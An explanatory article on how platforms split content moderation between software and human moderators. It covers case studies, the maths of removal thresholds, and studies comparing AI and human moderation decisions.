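# Human–machine value misalignment in content moderation, and building moderators' judgement into automated decisions

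## How platforms divide moderation between software and people

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform leaves up, restricts or takes down. Large platforms mostly use hybrid moderation, in which software and human moderators decide on posts within one workflow. A moderator here is anyone who decides on posts, whether a contractor, an employee, a policy expert or a volunteer. Software and moderators often reach different decisions about the same post. Sometimes one of them has made a factual error. In other cases the cause is value misalignment, meaning that the company has set the software to pursue one aim, usually keeping some measured harm low, while the moderator has a different or broader aim.

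Software came into moderation through spam filters and lists of banned words. Platforms later added hash matching, which compares a short digital fingerprint of a file with the fingerprints of known child abuse or terrorist material. In 2017, Facebook still described its use of artificial intelligence against extremist posts as "fairly recent", according to the American digital-rights group EFF (2026). A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. In 2020, the pandemic cut the human workforce while people spent more time online. Platforms added automation to fill the gap and kept it. The volume of content alone makes a return to purely human review hard to imagine. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content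 on Facebook and Instagram in three months, of which the company removed less than 1 percent.

### A speech in Pakistan's parliament

On 16 May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a ten-minute Facebook video of a politician from the province of Balochistan addressing parliament the day before. The authorities had arrested the former prime minister Imran Khan a week earlier, deadly clashes had followed, and national elections were approaching. According to the translation on Meta's case page, *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), the politician said conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged". He compared this to a myth about ancient Egyptians sacrificing people to stop the Nile from flooding, and counted himself among the guilty. Users shared the video about 20,000 times.

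According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's automated systems flagged the video as a possible violation 45 times between June and September 2023. Each flag created a report, and front-line reviewers looked at two of them. The first reviewer found no violation, but the second found that the video broke the Violence and Incitement rules. The video stayed up because the outlet's account belonged to cross-check, a Meta programme that gives posts from certain accounts an extra round of review. Meta's policy and subject-matter experts then reviewed the video and found no violation. Meta referred the case to the Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions and whose rulings bind the company, because two of Meta's declared values, voice and safety, conflicted. In April 2024 the Board upheld the decision to leave the video up.

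The Board gave two reasons. First, Meta's rules forbid calls for deadly violence but exempt posts, including news reports, that share such calls to raise awareness. When the outlet posted the video, that exemption appeared only in Meta's internal guidance to reviewers, so users could not have known of it. Second, the Board read the words as figurative because the speaker named no specific target, included himself, and came from a political culture where, according to the experts the Board consulted, provocative language is common. Meta told the Board that reviewers working at scale find it difficult to tell a credible threat from heated rhetoric, and that its expert teams drew the distinction here only after the post had reached them. It seems quite possible that Meta would have removed the same video on the second reviewer's decision if an ordinary account had posted it.

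### From upload to appeal

Platforms arrange the steps differently, and what follows leans on Meta's descriptions of its own system.

The first step is matching, in which software compares a new post with a store of items that somebody has already judged and treats a copy the same way as the original. Near copies are harder to match than exact ones, and Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) illustrates why with three images. One shows a false headline about public health, another is a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar across the top, and in the third, two small changes of wording have made the headline true. Matching loose enough to catch the screenshot may also take down the corrected version, and tightening it to spare that version may let the screenshot through.

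A post that matches nothing goes to a classifier, a model that gives it a score, typically an estimate of the probability that it breaks a given rule. Engineers train the classifier on a large body of past decisions, so it reproduces earlier moderators' judgements, good or bad. A large language model can do the same job with the written rules in its instructions, a method called policy-as-prompt. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google, reports that running such a model on every post is often too slow and expensive. Platforms therefore tend to use small, fast models for most posts and large ones for grey areas such as sarcasm or veiled harassment. By mid-2026 language models had taken over half of the review requests that Meta used to give to people, and the company planned to raise their share to 90 percent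 for some types of content by the end of the year (heise online, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, 2026, drawing on the Financial Times). In November 2026 Meta said that these systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people, while employees complained that the systems missed nuance and took down harmless posts (Harrison Dupré, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026).

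At Meta, one model predicts how likely a post is to violate the rules, and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a reviewer. The system acts when the model's score is above a set threshold. A platform might remove everything that scores above 0.95, publish everything below 0.6, and escalate the rest, which means sending it to a person instead of letting the software decide, perhaps hiding the post until that person has reviewed it. The decision depends on more than the probability of a violation. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* explains that Meta's classifiers also score how severe the violation would be and how fast the post is spreading.

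Some posts then go to human reviewers, who each work through a queue. Meta found that reviewers under an earlier system spent too much time on mild or plainly harmless posts, so it now ranks the queue to move the potentially most harmful ones forward. A user's report does not guarantee human review, because software settles the report alone when it can analyse the post.

The last stage is appeal. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules. The Oversight Board reports that eight in ten of the people appealing used a new option to explain what they had meant. Of those, one in five said they were raising awareness and one in three said they were joking. No classifier had these explanations when it scored the posts. An appeal can be decided without a person, though European law now requires qualified staff to supervise how platforms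 handle complaints. In 2023, software removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, then rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score.

### Counting the mistakes

A system that decides whether to remove posts can make a wrongful removal (a false positive), taking down a post that the rules allow, or a missed violation (a false negative), leaving up one that they forbid. Two ratios summarise these errors. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed. The table compares the same classifier at two thresholds on an invented batch of 1,000 posts, 50 of which break the rules.

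| | Remove above 0.9 | Remove above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 30 | 45 |
| Rule-breaking posts left up (missed violations) | 20 | 5 |
| Allowed posts removed (wrongful removals) | 6 | 45 |
| Allowed posts left up | 944 | 905 |
| Precision | 30 of 36 (83%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| Recall | 30 of 50 (60%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |

Lowering the threshold catches 15 more violations but also wrongly removes 39 more posts. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the posts are. Most people would accept it if the 15 were credible death threats, but few would if they were mild insults and the 39 were news reports. Whoever sets the threshold, not the classifier, makes that choice. Overall accuracy doesn't help in making it, since a system that removed nothing would be right about 950 posts in 1,000.

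The real violation rate is also much lower than 5 percent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimated that violent and graphic content made up 0.15 to 0.16 percent of what people saw on Facebook. That figure counts views, not posts, and describes what remains after removals, so it is only a rough guide. If 1.5 posts in 1,000 broke the rules and the classifier in the table kept the same error rates, about one removal in eight would be correct at the higher threshold and about one in 36 at the lower one. More of the removals would be mistaken because there would be many more acceptable posts for each violating one, even though the classifier was no worse than before. This is a good reason to require very high scores before software removes anything on its own.

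Meta has published a global measure of "enforcement precision" since the third quarter of 2025. Precision does not measure missed violations, so a platform that removed only one post all year would score 100 percent if that removal was correct.

The figures in the table also depend on knowing which 50 posts break the rules. In practice, people decide this by labelling samples, and how they label changes over time. Meta reported that the measured share of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram had risen from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. It attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, so the posts themselves may have changed little.

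### Who the moderators are

Outsourced contractors have long done much of the front-line reviewing. Meta has paid moderators at firms such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Much of the work goes to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. *Inside content moderation*, by Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, describes how people there review highly distressing material in precarious jobs while companies in richer countries write most of the guidelines. Contractors can leave a post up, take it down or escalate it, but they have no say over the rules and must apply even those they think are wrong.

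Employees take the cases that contractors pass upward. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) gives the example of suspected bullying, where the right decision often depends on how two people know each other. Such a post goes first to reviewers with the relevant language and subject knowledge, then, if necessary, to specialists in the company's operations or content policy teams. Policy experts have the widest powers among the staff because they write the rules and interpret them in hard cases. Under Meta's plan for AI-led enforcement, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), expert teams still make some decisions, including the final ones on appeals against disabled accounts.

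Meta's policy experts are sometimes stricter than its front-line reviewers. In another case from Pakistan, which concerned people accused of blasphemy, users repeatedly reported a post, but several reviewers found no violation. The post reached the policy experts only after an automated system flagged it, apparently once it had gone viral. The experts found that it broke the rules. The Oversight Board agreed and called for better training of front-line reviewers.

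On Reddit, a site made up of many separate forums, the company sets rules for the whole site, and volunteer moderators from each community write and enforce further rules for their own forum, as Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* explains. These volunteers can therefore decide what the local rules should be, which paid contractors cannot. Moderators' views can differ considerably depending on their role, and even people in the same job may disagree, as the two reviewers in the Pakistani case did.

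### Why software and a moderator disagree

When software and a moderator reach different decisions about a post, there are three possible reasons.

One is error, where a person or system gets wrong something it had the means to get right. The error can be a person's even when software removes the content. A human reviewer at Meta wrongly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to one of the company's matching banks, the stores of judged items described above, and the software, working as designed, then removed the cartoon wherever it appeared. According to the Oversight Board, 98 percent of the 215 users who appealed won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

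Software can also miss context. A user in Brazil posted an image on Instagram to teach people the symptoms of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Meta's rules allow nudity for medical or educational purposes, but its classifier detected the nudity and missed the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top. Meta later improved its detection of such cues, and over 30 days in early 2023 the change helped send 2,500 posts to human review that software would previously have removed. Moderators can lack context as well. Whether a slur is an attack or a reclaimed word can depend on who uses it, and Meta sometimes gives its reviewers background on such words before they decide.

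Only the third reason, value misalignment, is a difference of aims. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed posts from Israel and Gaza under four policies, including those on hate speech and graphic violence. This reduced missed violations, but the Oversight Board found that it also removed a great deal of content that broke no rule. The posts' scores stayed the same, but Meta was now willing to accept more wrongful removals to avoid a missed violation. A moderator could accept a classifier's estimate that a video from a bombed hospital has, say, a 40 percent chance of breaking the rule on graphic violence, and still think it wrong to remove the video because the public has a strong interest in seeing it.

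A rough test for value misalignment is whether the two sides would still disagree if they had the same facts and all mistakes were corrected. If so, they disagree about what moderation is for, and otherwise the cause was error or missing context. Real cases are often mixed, and outsiders rarely have the records to sort them out. The 45 flags on the Pakistani video look mostly like missing context, since the caption repeated the call for hangings and the exemption depended on who had posted the video and why. The reasons for the two reviewers' disagreement are not public. Meta presented the case as a conflict between voice and safety, but the Board thought the video clearly complied with the rules, which makes the case a weaker example of value misalignment. It would be a strong example if Meta had deliberately set its software to remove every call for a hanging before an election, knowing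 that this would also remove news reports, and a reviewer who fully understood that policy had still wanted to keep the video up.

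## Comparing what the software aims at with what moderators aim at

To turn a classifier's score into a decision, a company must judge how bad each kind of mistake would be. That judgement sets the system's risk objective, the measured harm or cost the company wants to keep low. Moderators also have aims, but they rarely write them down as numbers.

### From two costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules. Leaving the post up is a mistake only if it does break them, so the expected cost of leaving it up is p times the cost of a missed violation. Removing it is a mistake only if the rules allow it, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful removal. A system that minimises expected cost therefore removes the post when

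p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a wrongful removal).

Collecting the terms in p on the left and dividing gives

p > (cost of a wrongful removal) ÷ (cost of a miss + cost of a wrongful removal).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Two judges may agree that p is 0.4 for the same post but disagree about how serious each of the two mistakes is.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
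| Cost of a missed violation | 4 | 1 |
| Cost of a wrongful removal | 1 | 2 |
| Threshold | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| Expected cost of leaving the post up | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Expected cost of removing it | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Decision | Remove | Keep |

The judges agree on the facts and still decide differently, so their disagreement is purely value misalignment. They disagree only on posts that score between 0.20 and 0.67. Both keep posts that score below that range and remove posts that score above it, so a sample of mostly obvious cases could make two people with very different values look alike.

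The threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful removal is relative to a miss, so that ratio can be worked out from the threshold. A system that removes posts above 0.9 behaves as if a wrongful removal were nine times as bad as a miss. At 0.6, the figure is one and a half times. The company may never have considered this ratio and may have picked 0.9 to hit a precision target. The calculation also changes if posts can be escalated, since escalation has its own drawbacks. The implied ratio is still useful because a moderator can judge whether it seems right. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, applies the same rule but treats a miss as five times as bad as a wrongful removal, which puts the threshold at 0.167, and calls the choice "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant".

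The rule also assumes that the score is a true probability, and often it isn't. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments from a public collection that records what share of human raters called each comment toxic. On average, only about half the raters called a comment toxic when the model scored it 0.97, and 24 percent did when the model scored it 0.5. So a company that set the threshold at 0.5, intending to treat missed toxic comments and wrongful removals as equally bad, would remove some comments that only about a quarter of raters found toxic. That policy makes sense only for someone who thinks a miss is about three times as bad as a wrongful removal.

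Yadav points out that when half the raters call a comment toxic, the figure reflects a split in values, not a 50 percent chance that some fact will turn out one way. Separating facts (in p) from values (in the costs) works best for rules with conditions that anyone can check, such as whether a photograph shows a nipple. With a word like "toxic", p already reflects some of the disagreement about values.

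### What companies count as a cost

Companies have no ready measure of the harm a missed violation does, so they tend to use something they can count. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025), a paper on the order in which human reviewers should see posts, describes minimising the number of policy-violating views as a typical objective. Its model measures the harm of leaving a post in the queue by the number of violating views the post is expected to collect while it waits. Counting views is sensible because a threat that thousands of people see does more damage than one nobody sees, but this objective ignores wrongful removals. The omission matters little when a person makes the final decision. If software used the same objective to decide which posts to remove, its best policy would be to set the removal threshold at zero and remove everything.

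Fear of losing users often pushes a business the other way, towards leaving posts up. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) simulates a platform on which one of the automated moderators takes into account the activity and engagement that the platform can expect to lose after acting against a user. This loss counts against correct removals as well as wrongful ones. If the first judge in the table adds a penalty of 1.5 for lost activity to every removal, its threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.50. The post with p = 0.4 now stays up, although the judge's estimate of p and the weight it gives to wrongful removals have not changed.

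People in the industry describe much the same pressure. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran workshops with 33 practitioners from technology companies and civil society, ranging from part-time moderators to vice presidents. One said that at Facebook anything that reduces harm also reduces engagement, which affects the share price. Another thought that much moderation was about compliance, with companies removing bad content "because we'll get in trouble" instead of asking whether people were getting hurt.

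How much trouble a platform faces for failing to remove content depends on the country. Chinese law makes platforms take "primary responsibility" for governing content, as *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* explains, so failures there have more serious consequences. In 2018 the app of the video site Bilibili disappeared from mobile stores for a month after the company published content that the authorities considered inappropriate. By the end of 2020 moderators made up 28 percent of its staff, up from 21 percent, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Content Moderators Are Overworked and Chronically Stressed*. Advertising revenue can also directly affect what gets removed. In an interview published in English as ChinaFile's *'Survival Comes First'*, a moderator at a large Chinese internet company says he removes advertisements by any firm that is not on a list of the company's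 partners, a practice that seems to protect only the company.

Companies mostly count the mistakes that someone can make them answer for. One of Blackwell's participants said that people notice a bad removal straight away and lose trust, whereas the damage from doing too little builds up slowly and is hard to quantify, so companies lean towards doing nothing. A platform facing a strict regulator has the opposite bias, because failing to remove a harmful post brings immediate trouble. In both cases, the company can easily overlook a person who needed a post and never found it.

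Counting mistakes post by post also misses how people change their behaviour. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) models users who adjust what they post in response to a filter. The filter reduces harmful distortion most when its cut-off sits where content is most concentrated, because it influences the most people there. Moving the cut-off towards the extremes preserves more speech, which the paper measures as the share of content still allowed, so no single position is best for both goals. A post that someone tones down or decides not to write is neither a wrongful removal nor a missed violation, so it would not appear in the table above.

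### What moderators are trying to do

Hybrid moderation can be described as a division between cleaning and care. Machines do the cleaning by removing spam, insults and anything else that moderators have removed many times before, while human moderators provide care by paying attention to the people in a conversation and what they need from it.

Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi (2020), in *Automating Society Report 2020*, describe how a company built a moderation model for Suomi24, one of Finland's largest online forums, using the forum moderators' past removals. The forum receives about 315,000 comments a month. The model accepts or rejects messages, and may refer a message to a human moderator when it is borderline or unlike anything in the model's data. Because the model only mirrors past removals, its decisions also reflect human aims, but these are the aims moderators had when they made those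 removals.

Moderators change their minds. On a Reddit forum for people who use drugs, one volunteer moderator used to remove any post by someone taking opioids with benzodiazepines or alcohol. The volunteer now sometimes leaves such posts up, reasoning that warnings from several other users may do more good than a single removal notice. A model trained on the earlier removals would keep removing these posts until it was trained on enough of the newer decisions.

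Wang, Clarke and colleagues (2025) interviewed that volunteer and six others for *Critical Challenges in Content Moderation for People Who Use Drugs (PWUD)*. The interviews covered three harm reduction forums, the largest with over a million subscribers. Harm reduction means limiting the damage that drugs do to people's health and lives without insisting that they stop. The researchers also had access to one forum's moderation logs and its settings for AutoMod, Reddit's tool for acting on posts that match keywords or patterns, so they could ask about real removals.

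AutoMod once removed a question about how long a drug stays detectable in the blood because it resembled discussion of drug tests, which the forum bans. The moderator who gave this example considered the removal a mistake. They also wanted AutoMod to remove a question about where to buy heroin on holiday but keep a report by someone who had taken heroin on holiday, a distinction that keyword rules handle badly. Another rule still searched for the misspelling "stuffs", which scammers had used in a long-finished spam campaign. These failures come from missing context or outdated rules. The moderators write AutoMod's rules themselves, and if the tool could read posts as they do, the disagreement would disappear.

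Concern for users' safety can make the moderators remove posts that a general filter for drug promotion might let through. They remove advice that would have a beginner take a dangerously large dose, even when the writer sounds friendly and confident. They also restrict requests to identify a substance by its appearance, since one drug can come in many forms, and steer people towards chemical testing. Missing a dangerous post could lead to a poisoning, while wrongly removing a post could withhold a warning that would have saved someone. When both errors are this harmful, the ratio between their harms may be quite ordinary and the threshold somewhere near the middle. A better estimate of p helps most, and a moderator needs to know some pharmacology to make one.

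The moderators' aims do conflict with those of Reddit itself. The company forbids any discussion that helps people obtain drugs and has closed forums for allowing it. According to one moderator, users could review sellers before Reddit began officially enforcing the ban in 2017, and the reviews warned others about bad batches. The moderators now enforce the ban strictly and have AutoMod look for sellers' names. They know this also removes genuine safety advice, and one called it "a compromise I don't like."

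The formula shows why someone who values safety advice would still do this. Suppose a moderator rates the harm of wrongly removing such advice at 2, which is high, but the harm of missing a post about buying drugs at 50, because Reddit might close the whole forum. The threshold is then 2 ÷ 52, or about 0.04, so the moderator would remove nearly anything that looks like a question about buying drugs. In the moderation log, these removals would look the same as removals by someone who had no interest in harm reduction.

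Wang and colleagues conclude that rules meant to limit a platform's legal liability can undermine moderators' protective work. This is convincing as an account of how these moderators see their job, but weaker as a claim about health, because the study interviewed no ordinary forum members and did not measure whether the old reviews had prevented any poisonings. Only seven of the 14 invited moderators completed the interviews.

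Paid staff give a similar account of their motives. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) draws on interviews, held between June 2023 and July 2024, with 47 current and former professionals in trust and safety, the industry's name for work against harmful content and behaviour. The interviewees said they wanted to protect users and online spaces, and that they enjoyed the intellectual challenge and the quality of their colleagues. Shulruff and Menking note that earlier research by Denyer Willis, which included 64 interviews, had found such professionals mainly focused on protecting their companies.

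The two findings may be compatible. Shulruff and Menking recruited many of their interviewees at industry events or through other interviewees, and most were or had been managers or directors. People like that probably care about users, or they would have left for easier jobs in technology. But people interviewed about their motives explain why they took up the work, and they may still spend much of the week keeping the company out of trouble. The interviewees complained of having responsibility with limited autonomy.

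Blackwell's participants agreed that good moderation should be principled, consistent, contextual, proactive, transparent and accountable. Some of these aims can conflict. One participant who moderates a community described a swear word that is unacceptable in the United States and ordinary in Australia. Removing it everywhere would impose American norms, but leaving it up means that many readers will see it as misogyny. Transparency and accountability concern how a platform treats people after it has decided. A user whose post disappears without explanation has a complaint even if the removal was correct. No choice of threshold can resolve that complaint, so a company could weigh wrongful removals against missed violations correctly and still fall short of what these practitioners want.

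Consistency can also conflict with a risk objective. In the *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* simulation, one automated moderator starts with a removal threshold of 0.7 on a scale of harmfulness, then lowers it whenever harm across the platform rises above a target and raises it when harm falls below the target. This keeps total harm near the target, but the moderator may remove one post and leave up an identical one because of what other people posted that day. A human moderator who believes that like cases should be treated alike would object to this, even if the software had better data about the two posts.

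### Regulating what surrounds a post

The drug-forum moderators worry mostly about whether software can identify what a post means. On Chinese short-video platforms, automated moderation is reportedly moving away from judging meaning at all. In *When content moderation is not about content*, Li and Zhou (2024) draw on expert interviews and documents to argue that these platforms increasingly regulate the "ambient element", their term for the information that immediately surrounds a piece of content and gives it its overall character and impact. Under that definition, two copies of the same clip could be moderated differently because of what appears around them.

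Li and Zhou regard this as a more proactive approach, intended to create a good environment for users in general, than reacting to individual posts and trying to stay neutral about information. Blackwell's participants also wanted more proactive moderation, but they meant measures such as teaching users the rules or asking "Are you sure you want to send that?" before a post goes out. Those measures leave the decision with the user, whereas on the Chinese platforms somebody else has to decide what a beneficial environment is.

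The shift also changes what moderators and the software can disagree about. If software limits a clip because of its surroundings, a moderator may be right that the clip breaks no rule and still have given no reason, by the platform's standard, to restore it. For example, a warning about a contaminated drug might be accurate and useful to a few people but unwelcome in a feed that the company wants to keep wholesome.

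### Working under quotas

The contrast between caring people and cold machines fits volunteers and senior staff better than it fits the front-line moderators who do most of the reviewing. Front-line moderators also work to targets that their employers set. Nor are humans always more accurate than the software. At the Finnish newspaper Iltalehti, which receives 300,000 to 400,000 comments a month, human moderators typically made the mistaken removals, according to the Kone Foundation.

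In 2022 Sixth Tone interviewed former moderators at large Chinese companies. A former team leader at Bilibili said that moderators had to process at least 1,600 video clips in a 12-hour shift, or one every 27 seconds without breaks. Some got through 2,900, or one every 15 seconds. ByteDance, which runs the Chinese version of TikTok, graded its moderators from A to D each month and asked those who got a D twice in a row to resign. Another Bilibili moderator recalled that night shifts led her to make more errors and that the company cut her pay for them. Conditions may vary a good deal. *The manufacturing of (Un)stability* (2026), which draws on fieldwork and 21 interviews, finds that moderation has become a relatively stable occupation for many workers in China. Moderators who hope to keep a stable job, however, have all the more reason to meet its targets.

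Speed targets limit what moderators can aim at, because context takes time to find. At 15 seconds a clip, a moderator doesn't have time to watch a ten-minute speech in Pakistan's parliament to work out whether the speaker was speaking literally. Blackwell's participants reported the same problem with average handling time, a common measure of how long a moderator takes over each decision. Two of them said productivity targets lead moderators to take shortcuts, which cause mistakes.

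If a company scores moderators' accuracy by how often their decisions match an auditor's, the safest course for a moderator is to predict what the auditor would say. A moderator who thinks that a rule is wrong, or that a post deserves an exception, risks a lower score by acting on that view. High agreement between moderators and auditors may then show only that the moderators have learned what the company wants.

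Penalties can also weigh much more heavily on one kind of mistake. The moderator in the ChinaFile interview, an outsourced worker who uses the pseudonym Chen Lijia, said his only source of stress was the fear of failing to remove something. The company had told recruits it would fire anyone who missed forbidden content, although managers overlooked minor cases. He mentioned no penalty for removing too much. If a miss is 20 times as bad for a moderator as a wrongful removal, counting worry and the risk to his job, his personal threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.05, whatever he thinks of the post.

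Chen reads banned books and foreign news, so he recognises coded references to the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 that his superiors had not heard of. Software has difficulty recognising such references. When he finds new code words, he reports them and the company adds them to its automatic filter. The same sensitivity to meaning helps moderators on the drug forums keep useful posts up, but Chen uses it to take down posts about events that have long interested him, on behalf of a Communist Party he says he has long disliked.

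Moderators in Chen's position still have some discretion, and Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Unpacking platform governance through meaningful human agency*, study how Chinese moderators use it to balance conflicting demands. An outsourced worker's discretion can be very narrow. Chen once saw a post asking why the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek had not assassinated Mao Zedong when Mao was in Chongqing. He thought the question was normal, but his superiors wanted it removed. He resisted for a while and then deleted it. Any record of that decision would presumably show that a human moderator had judged the post unacceptable.

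## Measuring how far software and moderators disagree

A moderation log often records only the final decision on a post, so it doesn't show what the software and the moderator would each have decided alone. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) uses records from the comment sections of AOL, a US news portal, which run on OpenWeb's software. For each comment, the records contain the AI system's first decision and the final decision of a paid professional moderator trained by OpenWeb. OpenWeb also asked 863 registered users what they would have done.

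### Ten comments on AOL

Barnoy analysed ten real comments, two from each of five categories: violence, doxxing (exposing someone's private details), hate speech, sexual explicitness and personal attacks. OpenWeb chose them, in consultation with the research team, as typical examples of each problem, so they are much worse than the average comment. The AI system either published a comment and sent it to a moderator to check, or held it until a moderator approved it. Users saw only the text, not what the AI or the moderator had decided, and chose whether to leave the comment up or remove it. They made 8,588 decisions.

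| Comment | AI's first decision | Professional's decision | Users who would publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doxxing A | Publish | Publish | 91% |
| Doxxing B | Publish | Block | 78% |
| Personal attack A | Publish | Publish | 83% |
| Personal attack B | Hold | Block | 56% |
| Violence A | Publish | Publish | 82% |
| Violence B | Hold | Block | 51% |
| Sexually explicit A | Publish | Block | 67% |
| Sexually explicit B | Publish | Publish | 45% |
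| Hate speech A | Publish | Block | 58% |
| Hate speech B | Hold | Publish | 50% |

The AI leaned towards publishing 70 percent of the time, users 66 percent and professionals 50 percent. The AI and the professionals differed on four comments, including both hate speech comments. Each category had only two comments, so this is weak evidence about hate speech in general. Users responded very differently to the two comments on violence, and also to the two personal attacks.

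### Working out kappa

The AI and the professionals agreed on six comments out of ten, but two judges deciding at random would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement. The calculation starts by sorting the ten comments by the AI's decision and the professionals' decision.

| | Professional publishes | Professional blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publishes | 4 | 3 | 7 |
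| AI holds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The AI published 0.7 of the comments and the professionals published 0.5. If their decisions had nothing to do with each other, both would publish 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of the comments and both would restrict 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5, and

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

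That is low, but an estimate from ten comments is very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, which ranges from worse than chance to close agreement. If the AI had decided one comment differently, kappa could have been 0 or 0.4. A company would need about 370 comments to estimate kappa to within 0.1, assuming similar rates of publishing and agreement.

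Users agreed with the AI in 64.7 percent of decisions (kappa 0.189) and with the professionals in 54.3 percent (kappa 0.086). The raw percentages are easy to misread, because a system that published all ten comments without reading them would have agreed with users 66 percent of the time, slightly more often than the AI, but its kappa would have been zero. Users were so divided that no set of ten decisions could have matched more than 67 percent of theirs. The AI came close to that maximum, so its low kappa with users mostly reflects disagreement among the users.

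Barnoy also compared the two agreement rates user by user. Of the 863 users, 523 agreed more often with the AI, 118 agreed more often with the professionals, and the rest agreed equally with both. The average gap was 10.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 9.2 to 11.4. This narrow interval accounts for the uncertainty from which users OpenWeb happened to reach, but not from which comments it happened to pick. Only the four comments on which the AI and the professionals differed can contribute to the gap, and one of them, the second doxxing comment, accounts for about half of it. The finding that users side with the AI is therefore well supported for these ten comments but could easily change with a different set.

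The users surveyed were registered with OpenWeb and had volunteered, and they may be unusually tolerant. They would have published personal attacks in 70 percent of decisions, whereas participants surveyed by Barr in *Tackling misleading incivility online* generally favoured deleting insults. OpenWeb ran the survey and supplied the data, but Barnoy analysed the results independently. OpenWeb's AI system also drew on outside services such as Google's Perspective, which scores text for toxicity. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that Perspective is being phased out amid a wider shift to language models, so OpenWeb's current system may behave differently.

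### Which side is stricter

On AOL, professional moderators were stricter than the AI, contrary to the common belief that software removes too much and people restore it. The professionals blocked three comments that the AI had published and approved only one that it had held.

Some of this disagreement may be due to the workflow. The AI still sent the comments it published to a person, so "publish" meant only that a comment could be visible while it waited for review. The professional decided whether it should stay. A company could reasonably publish a doubtful comment for an hour and then block it, with no conflict between the aims of the two decisions. The three comments that the AI published and the professionals blocked are therefore weaker evidence of value misalignment than they seem.

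Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, found the opposite pattern on Reddit. They analysed 4.3 million actions from the public moderation logs of 24 forums, most of them political or controversial. About one action in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, took conflicting actions on the same item. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the item 95 percent of the time. When a bot acted first and a volunteer moderator acted last, the volunteer usually restored the comment straight away. Many of the bots were crude keyword filters. One filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren" and removed a comment containing the word "entrenched".

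How each set of records was made helps explain the difference. If a Reddit bot lets a bad comment through and a volunteer removes it, the log shows a single removal and no dispute. The log therefore captures bots' wrongful removals much better than the violations they miss. Barnoy's study has the reverse problem because it includes only comments that reached a professional. It omits comments the AI system rejected before a person saw them, where one would expect to find the system's harshest mistakes. Both findings can be true, and neither settles whether software in general is stricter than people.

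### Language models against working moderators

Modern language models interpret posts much better than keyword filters do, and several recent studies compare the models with working moderators on real posts. Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, has been useful for these comparisons because its moderation service publishes the labels it attaches to posts.

In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave seven models Bluesky's one-sentence definition of a rude post and asked whether each post met it. The models agreed with Bluesky's moderation service on 84 to 91 percent of posts. The human judges, who were the service's moderators and two of the researchers, agreed with one another on 83 to 92 percent, so the models were about as close to the moderators as other people were.

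However, the errors differed by category. On posts where all the human judges agreed, the models caught nearly all the rude ones but flagged 4 to 9 percent of the acceptable ones. With intolerance and threats, they hardly ever flagged an acceptable post, but most models missed considerably more violations. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference. The researchers left out replies, links and posts that mentioned other users, so context mattered less and the test was easier than real moderation in that respect.

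In the test on threats, Microsoft's content filter blocked 255 of the posts sent to GPT-5, and Chou and colleagues counted each of these as a "yes" from the model, although the filter had made the decision. Such a filter is meant to protect a company's AI service, while a moderator has to decide whether someone has made a threat, even if the two often reach the same decision.

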